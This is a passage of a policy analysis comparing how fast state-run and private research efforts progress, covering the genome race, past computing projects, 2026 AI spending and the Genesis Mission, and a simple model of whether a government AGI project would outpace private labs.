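| May 1998 | | Forms, aiming to finish in three years |
| Later in 1998 | Moves its target to 2003 and plans an early draft | |
| 1999 | Starts large-scale sequencing | Starts sequencing |
| February 2001 | Publishes a draft | Publishes a draft and stops |
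| April 2003 | Declares the sequence complete | |

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) reports that many observers credit Celera with this change. The timing supports them. The Wellcome Trust doubled its funding for British sequencing within days of Venter's announcement, and the public laboratories stopped insisting on near-perfect data so they could publish a draft sooner. But the public side had always planned to spend its early years on maps and technology before sequencing in bulk, and the new machines would have sped it up anyway. Without Celera the project might still have finished before 2005, though it probably would not have produced a draft by 2001.

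So the race shows that a state project can work well below its top speed until a competitor threatens to overtake it. It does not show that the company was more efficient.

#### What private ownership cost

Celera let academic researchers use its data free for non-commercial work, but drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Any company that wanted to sell a product based on one of Celera's genes also had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, which had happened for all of them by 2003.

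The published version, Williams (2013), used this to measure how ownership affects later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been sequenced only by Celera in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of that gap existed from the start because the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes first. So Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased when Celera's restrictions ended. A third test compared 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with 635 that did so in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it would be in, so the timing was close to chance. As of 2008, scientists had still linked the genes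 restricted for the extra year to a disease or other trait less often than the genes freed in 2002.

Taking all three tests together, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. This is strong evidence, and the damage persisted even though the restrictions lasted at most two years. A likely reason is that companies didn't want to invest in a genetic test and then negotiate with Celera from a weak position.

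Even so, the race may have been good for research overall. If the genes freed in 2002 were restricted for one year and those freed in 2003 for two, the restrictions add up to about 2,300 gene-years. Competition from Celera would have more than offset this if it made the other 26,200 genes available just over a month earlier on average. Williams makes the same point without the arithmetic, and suggests that a government could have bought Celera's data and released them at once.

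### Two earlier state projects in computing

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry planned to build, within ten years, a new kind of computer that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, translate languages and hold a conversation. A new central institute ran the research with staff on loan from Japan's largest electronics companies, and the government spent about $400 million.

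The researchers committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They built machines with hundreds of processors that did this very quickly, and the software to run them. But the machines could not converse or translate as planned, and almost nobody bought them. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it.

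The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted to combine faster chips, parallel computers and AI software in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders. The vehicle could follow a road slowly but had trouble with shadows and changes in light. The pilot's assistant never went into service. The naval system did best, and the Pacific Fleet used part of it. DARPA cut the AI work sharply in the late 1980s and shifted its focus to parallel computing, where the money had produced more useful results.

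People who worked on or studied these projects usually give three reasons for the shortfall. First, nobody knew how to make a machine reason about the everyday world, and writing rules by hand did not solve the problem. Second, Strategic Computing depended on chips, computers and software all improving on schedule, so a delay in one held up the others. Third, both projects developed specialised hardware while companies were making ordinary processors better and cheaper every year for a huge market. By the early 1990s, a standard workstation could often do the same work for much less money.

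Only the last of these counts in favour of private research, and it concerns hardware. Companies did no better on machine intelligence itself. American computer makers set up their own research consortium, MCC, partly in response to the Japanese project, and it did not produce a reasoning machine either. Many companies selling AI systems in the 1980s had failed by the end of the decade. A lack of knowledge held back both public and private researchers, so these failures are weak evidence about which of them was more efficient.

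### When state projects were fast

Four conditions recur in explanations of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Both projects met all four fairly well, so they can't show which conditions mattered, and cases that fit the conditions badly are more useful for that.

**A defined goal.** The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb that exploded and Apollo had to bring its astronauts back, so success was easy to judge. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with energy research, which was supposed to make energy more diverse, commercially viable and cleaner, aims that sometimes conflicted. But a clear goal doesn't help much if nobody knows how to reach it. Strategic Computing failed even though anyone could see whether its vehicle drove itself. A single goal also seems unnecessary as long as each team knows what would count as success, since OSRD had dozens of goals and achieved many of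 them.

**Known scientific principles.** James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, thought that research in a crisis must rely on "the basic knowledge at hand". The Manhattan Project fits this only in part. Physicists knew by 1939 that uranium atoms could split and release energy, but the project still put hundreds of millions of dollars into "unproven and hitherto unknown processes", in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from the reactors would not work in its planned bomb, and it had to develop a much harder design in about a year. So the engineering can be very uncertain. But the project had, from the start, a theory good enough to show that the goal was possible and roughly what it would take, which the Fifth Generation lacked. Of the four conditions, this one best separates the successes from the failures.

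**First call on people and materials.** According to an estimate in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the bomb took more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943. The figure comes from a popular history and is probably rough, but the project certainly had a very high priority. The government could give it that priority because the bomb was a small part of the cost of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it at $20 billion out of $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, or 0.6%.

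Between 1975 and 1980, energy research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average, but achieved much less. The Human Genome Project had no priority access to resources and bought its machines on the open market, yet it finished two years early. Such priority probably matters most when the main obstacle is something the state can requisition or build, such as an enrichment plant, and least when the obstacle is a missing idea.

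**No private rival.** A state project without a rival doesn't have to compete for staff, and it can keep its methods secret without worrying that a company will publish them first. But the Human Genome Project sped up when it got a rival. Competition may also have sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines, and at least didn't slow it down. According to Gross and Sampat, the US government explicitly modelled Operation Warp Speed on the Manhattan Project. The programme supported several competing companies, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines seven months after it began. The US government placed a large order for one of them, from Pfizer and BioNTech, but didn't fund its development.

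Governments usually take on projects that companies have no reason to attempt, so most state projects have no private rival, whether they succeed or fail. The lack of a rival therefore does little to explain why the famous projects were fast. The only direct race among them was to sequence the human genome, and the public and private sides each produced a draft in the same month.

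## Comparing the money, computing power and staff open to a state AGI project and to private labs

The public and private teams racing to sequence the human genome spent about the same amount on their drafts. In AI, companies are spending many times more than governments, and they also own most of the computers and employ most of the people who know how to use them. A state AGI project could take over some of these resources instead of matching them, so its resources would depend heavily on how it was set up.

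### What companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build much of the computing capacity that AI runs on. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks their capital spending, which is money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The table shows what they were expected to spend in 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
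| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | About $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the year's total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Even $720 billion is nearly four times what the federal government spent on all research in 2024.

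Only part of this money goes to AI research. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and many of the new chips will run models for customers instead of training new ones. These companies are also limited by supply as well as money. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI labs, get much of their computing power from companies like these. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI took in nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and had an operating loss of $12.3 billion, so its costs must have been about $19 billion.

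Neither total separates research spending from the cost of serving customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training. That share has probably fallen as the number of paying customers has grown. Even if only a third of Anthropic's third-quarter costs went to research, its research spending at that rate would exceed $23 billion a year.

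#### Anthropic's $895 billion

In a filing on November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

This is a total over almost two decades, and some of it may never be spent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total depends on contractual conditions or can be terminated. The near-term payments are more useful to compare with a government budget. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first year.

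Anthropic can't cover these payments from its current sales. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion works out at $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments alone. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which would cover about two years of payments at the initial rate. The plan depends on sales continuing to grow quickly or investors continuing to provide money.

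Adding Anthropic's commitments to the capital spending in the table would count some machines twice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $121.3 billion of the commitments are to Google's cloud business, and Google will use some of its own capital spending to provide that service.

The filing also shows that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. A government that decided to start an AGI project next year would also be buying at short notice, unless it used its legal powers to get priority over other customers.

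Matching Anthropic's computing payments for one year would cost more than a third of what the federal government spent on all research in 2024, though only about 1% of total federal spending. The United States could afford this, but Congress would have to approve a very large increase in federal AI spending.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it under the Department of Energy in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

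Genesis applies AI to science and is not a project to build AGI. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national initiative to build a scientific platform. The department now calls the AI in its projects "Super Intelligence", which can mislead, because the projects are much more specific. Those in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) include a computer model of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures for training AI, better tools for designing enzymes, and software to run particle accelerators. These could be excellent uses of AI, but none is an attempt to build a general system that competes with those of the private labs.

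Several different sums appear in reports on Genesis:

| Money | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments by federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Pledges from about 15 agencies |
| Company pledges to the Genesis consortium | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |
| First call for research teams | $293 million | Funding offered by the Energy Department |
| Larger awards announced in October 2026 | $159 million | Money for 12 projects |
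| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | About $468 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices |

Some of these amounts probably overlap, so they can't be added into a total. The $5 billion usually quoted as the budget combines pledges from many agencies, and Congress did not approve it as a single sum. The four large technology companies spent that much on capital projects about every two days in the third quarter.

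The Department of Energy announced nearly 300 projects in July (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026), and the first-year total reached 297 in October. The 12 larger awards average about $13 million each, which is a good-sized grant for a university team but would pay for less than two hours of Anthropic's computing commitments over the coming year.

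Companies supply much of the computing for Genesis. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia's pledge as the largest at $1 billion, then $500 million from AMD, another chip designer, and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also contributed. The value of these pledges is hard to judge because a computing credit may cost the company much less than its stated price. The pledges also show how much Genesis relies on the private labs, whose models its scientists will use.

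Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, said in an interview that a lack of money was keeping the programme from having the effect it should (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Wilkinson, 2026). Both chambers of Congress had rejected the $1.2 billion request. By late November they had not agreed on a final budget, and the Department of Energy was operating at the previous year's funding levels.

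According to Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research to Genesis. The wider budget makes the worry understandable. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that when the government announced the pledge in July, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. If Genesis grows while the total shrinks, other research must lose money, though this doesn't show that Gil's office moved it.

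### China and Europe

China's main national AI policy is also about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The state also supports AI companies through investment funds, including one of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) set up in early 2025. But the best-known Chinese models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, not from a government laboratory.

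The European Commission announced a plan in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI, much of it from private investors. It set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which companies and researchers would share. This would give Europe more computing power without creating a central state lab to use it.

### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI's 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers found that companies' share of total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The rest belonged to governments and universities or had mixed ownership. The study covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese and secret military machines are easy to miss, so the exact split is uncertain. Companies have greatly increased their spending since then, so their share is probably higher now.

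The largest supercomputers show the same gap. In early 2025, the leading one was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with about 200,000 chips. El Capitan, the US government's most powerful supercomputer, had about 22% as much computing power for AI.

Colossus was also much faster to build. xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024, while El Capitan took about five years from the 2019 contract to full operation. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because xAI put existing chips in an existing factory building, while the government ordered a machine whose chips did not yet exist. El Capitan is also mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, which requires more precise arithmetic than training AI does.

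El Capitan, the public machine, cost roughly 40% as much as Colossus for each unit of AI computing power. Its contract was worth about $600 million, while Epoch AI estimated the cost of Colossus's hardware at $7 billion. Part of the reason may be that the government had separately paid chip designers for some of the earlier research. Still, the comparison gives no sign that public ownership makes computers expensive. But the government waited a long time for delivery, and in a race the lower price would not make up for the delay.

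Glenn Lockwood, who worked at the Energy Department's supercomputing centre in Berkeley before joining Microsoft, gives several reasons why the government builds more slowly than companies do. Politics influences where the government puts its data centres, while companies can choose sites for their space, power and cooling. A 50-megawatt data centre seems large to the government but not to industry. And if a public supercomputer arrives six months late, some scientists have to wait, while the same delay could lose a company a lot of money.

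The government can offer useful resources, including land and access to power. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for companies to build AI data centres and power plants. That October it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build a machine with 100,000 advanced chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Arrangements like these could give a state project a large computer sooner than the El Capitan approach, but the government would depend on companies that also supply its private rivals.

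### Whether staff are the main limit

Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the biggest obstacle to a public rival to the AI industry is finding staff. The essay responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper that proposed the government develop its own AI with "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood thinks such people don't exist in AI, and that if the government trains its own experts, companies will offer them better jobs as soon as their skills become valuable.

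Lockwood says the government would need to offer competitive pay, a clear and compelling mission, and a workplace that supports its best people. Unstable budgets make this harder, because staff and partners can't rely on a project to last. Lockwood's suggestions include joint appointments with industry, sabbaticals, and staffing plans that assume people will keep leaving.

Private AI labs can pay staff far more than the main US federal pay scale allows, which was at most $195,200 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and Meta reportedly offered one young researcher $250 million over four years.

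But the pay gap comes more from government rules than from a shortage of money. Paying 1,000 researchers $2 million a year each would cost $2 billion, less than 3% of Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year. Contractor-run laboratories can already pay more than the civil service. A company working under a cost-plus contract could set any salary, although in 2025 the government would generally reimburse only about $670,000 per employee. Agencies can make exceptions to that limit for scientists and engineers.

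Higher pay would not solve every hiring problem. A secret project would usually need people with security clearances, which normally require US citizenship, and many of the leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. Some researchers would also refuse to work for the military. But the Manhattan Project recruited many of the world's best physicists without paying them fortunes, because they believed Germany might build a bomb first. A similar fear about China might attract AI researchers, but relying on it would be risky.

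Lockwood argues from experience on both sides, not from hiring data, and admits to not being an AI expert. Microsoft also sells the kind of computing that a public project might replace. Still, the basic point seems right for a new government laboratory. It is much weaker for a project that hires or takes over an existing lab, since the staff would already be there. Recruiting staff individually would also displace private research, because so few people have the necessary experience.

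### Five forms a state project could take

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated how likely various kinds of state project were to be the first to develop an AI system that makes leading teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. In principle, a team using the system for one week would make as much progress as a similar team working for ten weeks without modern AI. This target is narrower than AGI, but reaching it might lead to AGI quickly.

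The participants gave a 34% median probability, on average, that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first such system:

| Form | Probability | Where the staff and computers would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of labs led by the government | 14% | Several private labs |
| Single private contractor | 9% | One private lab |
| Government laboratory | 4% | New recruits, existing public laboratories and new machines |
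| Nationalised company | 4% | A private lab taken over partway through the work |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A private lab acting under government orders |

Only 4 of the 34 percentage points are for a government-run laboratory. In the other four forms, the state would use what private labs had already built. Workshop participants thought the government would prefer the less coercive options, partly because these would give it access to more private-sector talent.

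**A government laboratory** would offer the most direct control but would be the hardest to start, because it would have to recruit staff under the constraints Lockwood describes and find computing power that companies had not already reserved. The Energy Department's laboratories have experience with very large computers, but not with training the most advanced general-purpose models.

A single contractor would bring a working team and its computers, but the other labs would remain competitors and the government would come to depend on one supplier.

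A consortium of labs could combine the most computing power and staff. But the labs use different software and methods, and each would have reasons to hold back its best ideas from the others. Adding up their budgets therefore overstates what they could do together, at least at first.

Nationalisation would transfer a company's computers, models and contracts to the state, but its employees could resign. The legal route is also uncertain. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

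Under **legal compulsion**, the government would leave the company in private hands and order it to do the work. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of others, which would be a natural way to obtain chips. It is much less clear whether the Act would also let the government direct a lab's research for years, and researchers who objected could leave in this case too.

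### How to read the 34% forecast

The forecast applies only if someone in the United States is the first to build the system and does so by 2035. It leaves out the possibility that China builds it first or that nobody builds it by then. If the chance of meeting this condition were 80%, the overall probability that a US government project succeeds first by 2035 would be about 27%.

The workshop also defined a government-led project as one in which the government decides when development starts and stops, and acquires the finished model to use as it wishes. The government did not have to employ the researchers or choose their methods. A company that trained a model on its own initiative and later gave the government a copy would not count.

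The 34% forecast combines the chance that the government starts a project with the chance that the project then beats the private labs. A 40% chance of starting and an 85% chance of winning would give 34%, but so would an 85% chance of starting and a 40% chance of winning. The forecast therefore doesn't show how likely a state project would be to win if it started. A government could also "win" by nationalising the leading company shortly before it finished.

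The participants were very uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals that ran from 11% to 61% on average. The policy experts' average forecast was 40%, compared with 28% for the forecasters. Few participants changed their minds after the discussion. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at only 13%, although that is a somewhat different question.

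History gives no clear starting point either, because AGI could reasonably belong to any of the five groups in the list of 35 American innovations that the organisers gave participants. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, and 23% of past advances in AI. The AI group seems the most relevant to who has the staff and computers today, while the megaprojects show what the government has done when it was willing to pay.

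Participants also worried that AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise a project in time, especially since a system that speeds up research might not attract much public attention. That concern has become more pressing since Anthropic stated in its November 2026 filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, as Rijo reports. Anthropic's threshold differs from the workshop's tenfold one, but a government that began building a laboratory now might not have it running before the private labs' own AI was doing much of their research.

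## Estimating whether a state-run AGI effort would outpace private labs

A government could run an AGI project alongside the private labs, merge the labs into a project of its own, or pay one of them to do the work. The question of whether the state would be faster means something different in each case.

A state project running alongside the private labs would start behind them and have to overtake them while competing for the same chips and staff.

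If the state absorbed the leading labs, it would have no domestic rival left, though a foreign project could still beat it. The right comparison would then be with the date on which the first of those labs would have built AGI on its own. Nobody could observe that date after a merger, so a slow state project might look like a success because it finished first.

If the state hired a lab, the effect of the contract would be the difference between that lab's progress with it and without it. The other labs would continue their own work, so the contractor could speed up and still finish behind one of them.

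### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. The results are illustrations and not forecasts, because most of the numbers are guesses.

Relative speed = relative efficiency × (relative inputs)^λ

The formula compares the state project with a single private lab. Relative inputs are the project's staff and computing power divided by the lab's. Relative efficiency is the progress the project would make with the same staff and computing power as the lab, divided by the lab's progress. The exponent λ determines how much extra inputs help.

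λ is normally below one because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, use the same kind of power in a model of research across the whole economy, and call the duplication the "stepping on toes" effect. If two teams discover the same training method, the second discovery adds nothing. With λ at 1, twice the inputs would bring twice the progress. With λ at 0.5, they would bring only 41% more.

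Suppose the government pools three equal labs and λ is 0.5. Tripling the inputs then multiplies speed by 3^0.5, or 1.73. The *break-even efficiency*, at which the project would progress as fast as one of the labs, is 1/1.73, or 58%.

At 80% efficiency, the project would run 1.39 times as fast as a single lab (0.8 × 1.73). But merging three companies takes time. If research stopped for six months during the merger, the project would restart six months behind where a single lab would have been. It would then gain 0.39 months on that lab every month, so it would catch up about 16 months later (6/0.39), or 22 months after the merger began.

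The merger would therefore bring AGI sooner only if AGI was more than 22 months away:

| Time a private lab would have needed | Time the merged project would need | Effect of the merger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 3 months later |
| 22 months | 22 months | None |
| 36 months | 32 months | 4 months sooner |
| 60 months | 49 months | 11 months sooner |

### Which number decides the result

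The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Relative speed | Months to catch up after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 16 |
| Efficiency of 100% | 1.73 | 8 |
| Efficiency of 60% | 1.04 | 153 |
| Efficiency of 50% | 0.87 | Never |
| λ of 0.75 | 1.82 | 7 |
| λ of 0.25 | 1.05 | 114 |
| Five labs pooled | 1.79 | 8 |
| Two labs pooled | 1.13 | 46 |
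| Three-month standstill | 1.39 | 8 |
| Twelve-month standstill | 1.39 | 31 |

Efficiency matters most, because losing 10% of it would slow the project by 10%, while losing 10% of its inputs would slow the project by only 5%. Efficiency is also the hardest to predict. The length of the standstill doesn't affect whether the project can eventually overtake the labs, but it largely determines whether the project can do so in time. λ also matters a good deal, since the break-even efficiency is 76% when λ is 0.25 and 44% when λ is 0.75.

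The kind of inefficiency also makes a difference. Slow approvals, secrecy rules, audits and uncertain appropriations can hold up everyone on a project, however many people it has. Paying too much is less harmful. A government that pays twice the normal price for chips and staff gets half as many for its money, which has the same effect as a smaller budget. In the formula, this kind of waste belongs inside the brackets:

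Relative speed = (relative efficiency × relative inputs)^λ

The break-even efficiency for three pooled labs is then 33% for any value of λ. Most of the economic research measures output per dollar, which mixes the two kinds of inefficiency. A state project could do badly on that measure and still be fast, as the Manhattan Project was.

The same formula gives very different results for the other forms of state project. The table assumes that λ is 0.5, and the input figures are only examples:

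| Form of project | Inputs compared with the leading lab | Break-even efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| New government laboratory with a quarter of the leader's inputs | 0.25 | 200% |
| Contract that adds half as much again to the leader's inputs | 1.5 | 82% |
| Merger of the leader with two labs half its size | 2 | 71% |
| Merger of three equal labs | 3 | 58% |

A new government laboratory would have to be twice as efficient as the leading lab just to progress at the same rate, and even then it would never make up its late start. Nothing in the economic evidence suggests such efficiency is realistic. The state could reduce the requirement only by spending far more or by taking chips and staff away from private labs.

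A government contract would speed up a lab less than a merger would, but it would interrupt the lab's work less. A lab with 50% more inputs and 90% of its old efficiency would run 10% faster, and would make up for a one-month interruption in about 10 months. But if the government only paid for work the lab had already planned, the lab's inputs wouldn't rise, and any loss of efficiency would slow it down.

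### What is lost when rivals merge

The merged project would have to beat whichever lab would have finished first, not just the typical lab used in the comparison so far. Three labs trying different approaches have three chances to find a fast one.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The first two conditions fit AGI well. The third is doubtful, because a convincing test of a new approach may require a very large training run.

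*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes a good design if it finds one and a poor one if it doesn't.

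| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a poor design. Scherer added the option in the last row, which is the cheapest but also the slowest, and criticised Nelson for leaving it out. The more valuable an early result is, the stronger the case for building prototypes at the same time.

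If Nelson's figures applied to the three labs, merging them would help much less. Going from three approaches to one would lengthen the expected time by 25%, from 46.5 to 58 months. A merged project that backed a single approach would therefore have to work 25% faster to make up for the lost variety, and its break-even efficiency would rise from 58% to 72%. At 80% efficiency, its advantage would fall from 39% to 11%, and catching up after the standstill would take about 54 months instead of 16. The probabilities in Nelson's example are invented, so these figures show only that the loss from backing one approach could be large.

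A merged project could avoid the loss by keeping several teams. In Nelson's example, three rival companies that each completed their own aircraft would spend an expected $270 million between them. A single funder could run three prototypes, drop two, and finish just as quickly for $90.8 million. It could also move staff from the dropped teams to the one doing best. The example therefore supports running parallel teams, which can all have the same owner.

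A single management might not keep paying for approaches it had come to doubt, though the Manhattan Project did. Scherer notes that the ranking of methods for making bomb fuel changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. A government with less money or patience might have funded only the favourites.

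Private competition doesn't guarantee useful variety either. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which uncertainty justifies some duplication but competing firms may do too much of it. Dasgupta and Maskin noted in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that many ways of attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, so rivals can easily end up trying the same ones. AI labs may be an example. Chessen and Martell (2025) write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that private companies invest heavily in transformers, the design behind today's large language models. If all three labs were pursuing nearly the same approach, merging them would lose little variety.

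But similar labs would also gain less from pooling their knowledge. Labs already learn from each other's products and publications and hire each other's staff. To that extent, each lab's progress already includes some of its rivals' work, and the factor of 1.73 is too high.

### Which evidence fits each number

Inputs are the easiest of the four to estimate, because companies report what they spend and analysts can count many of the chips. The estimate should measure what the project would have after any resignations and cancelled contracts, which could be much less than the labs had before.

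There is no good estimate of λ for AI labs. Jones and Williams explain why it might be below one but don't measure it. The study of extra medical research money after the 2008 crisis suggests that additional funding produces less than the usual budget does, but it doesn't give a value of λ for other fields.

History is also a poor guide to the standstill from merging private labs. The atomic bomb project lost about two years to a weak committee before it got started, but it didn't have to merge companies that were already doing the work. Operation Warp Speed moved quickly partly because it left the vaccine companies separate.

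The evidence on efficiency doesn't settle whether a state-run effort would be faster, because it is compatible with efficiencies from about 30% to 100%, and the break-even figure is 58%. At the low end, NASA's revised estimates suggest that its traditional methods would have cost about three and a half times what SpaceX spent on Falcon 9, which implies an efficiency of 28%. Three pooled labs would then run at 92% of the speed of one if the whole difference came from overpaying, or at 49% if it all came from working more slowly. At the high end, the Energy Department's laboratories matched universities in patents per dollar, although universities aren't companies and the laboratories earned much less from licences. Chinese firms innovated more after privatisation, which suggests that private ownership has an advantage but doesn't provide a figure that fits the formula.

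Studies of crowding in and crowding out help estimate how much a contract would add to a lab's inputs. They suggest that public money usually adds to research inside companies. But they cover programmes that were small compared with private spending on AI, and they rarely show whether scarce staff came from a rival.

Estimates of the social return can't supply any of the four numbers, because they measure the value of research to everyone, not how soon a particular team reaches its goal. If two teams made the same discovery on the same day for the same money, and only one published it, they would be equally fast but have very different social returns. Economists also disagree about the size of these returns, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026).

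No study covers a leading AI lab working under state direction, so every efficiency figure relies on an analogy with rockets, weapons, medicines or ordinary manufacturing.

### The argument over a government project

The best-known case for a government project is "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. He predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected that the labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the large cloud companies, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

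This is mainly a claim about inputs, and a strong one at that scale. If λ is 0.5, a project with ten times the inputs of the leading lab would match it with only 32% of its efficiency. But the project couldn't buy chips that factories haven't made yet, so its inputs would rise much more slowly than its budget.

Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a government project concern security and control more than speed. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its models from determined Chinese spies, and that a chief executive shouldn't command something that could become the most powerful military weapon. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar security argument, but also warns that a national project would be difficult to set up and secure. These reasons could justify a project slower than the labs. If China can copy each American advance, a faster American lab speeds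 up China as well, so a slower but more secure project might keep a larger lead.

Aschenbrenner admits that a government project might not be competent and calls this perhaps the most important open question. Competence largely determines efficiency, so the essay leaves open the most important number in the calculation. Aschenbrenner thinks an early start would be better but expects the government to be late, as it was with the atomic bomb. An early start is also better in the calculation, because a merger helps only if AGI is still some way off.

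*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, calls for several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. One would build a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, where permits would be quick and military engineers could help with construction. A general would lead the project, as in Operation Warp Speed. Quick construction would shorten the initial delay, and running several programmes would keep the variety that Nelson valued.

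The memo's claim that several programmes would be affordable is much weaker. It rests on the idea that AGI isn't purely a matter of hardware, but the leading companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. If λ is 0.5 and three programmes share a fixed supply of chips and staff equally, each would run at 58% of the speed of a single programme that had everything, so the benefit of variety would have to outweigh that loss of speed.

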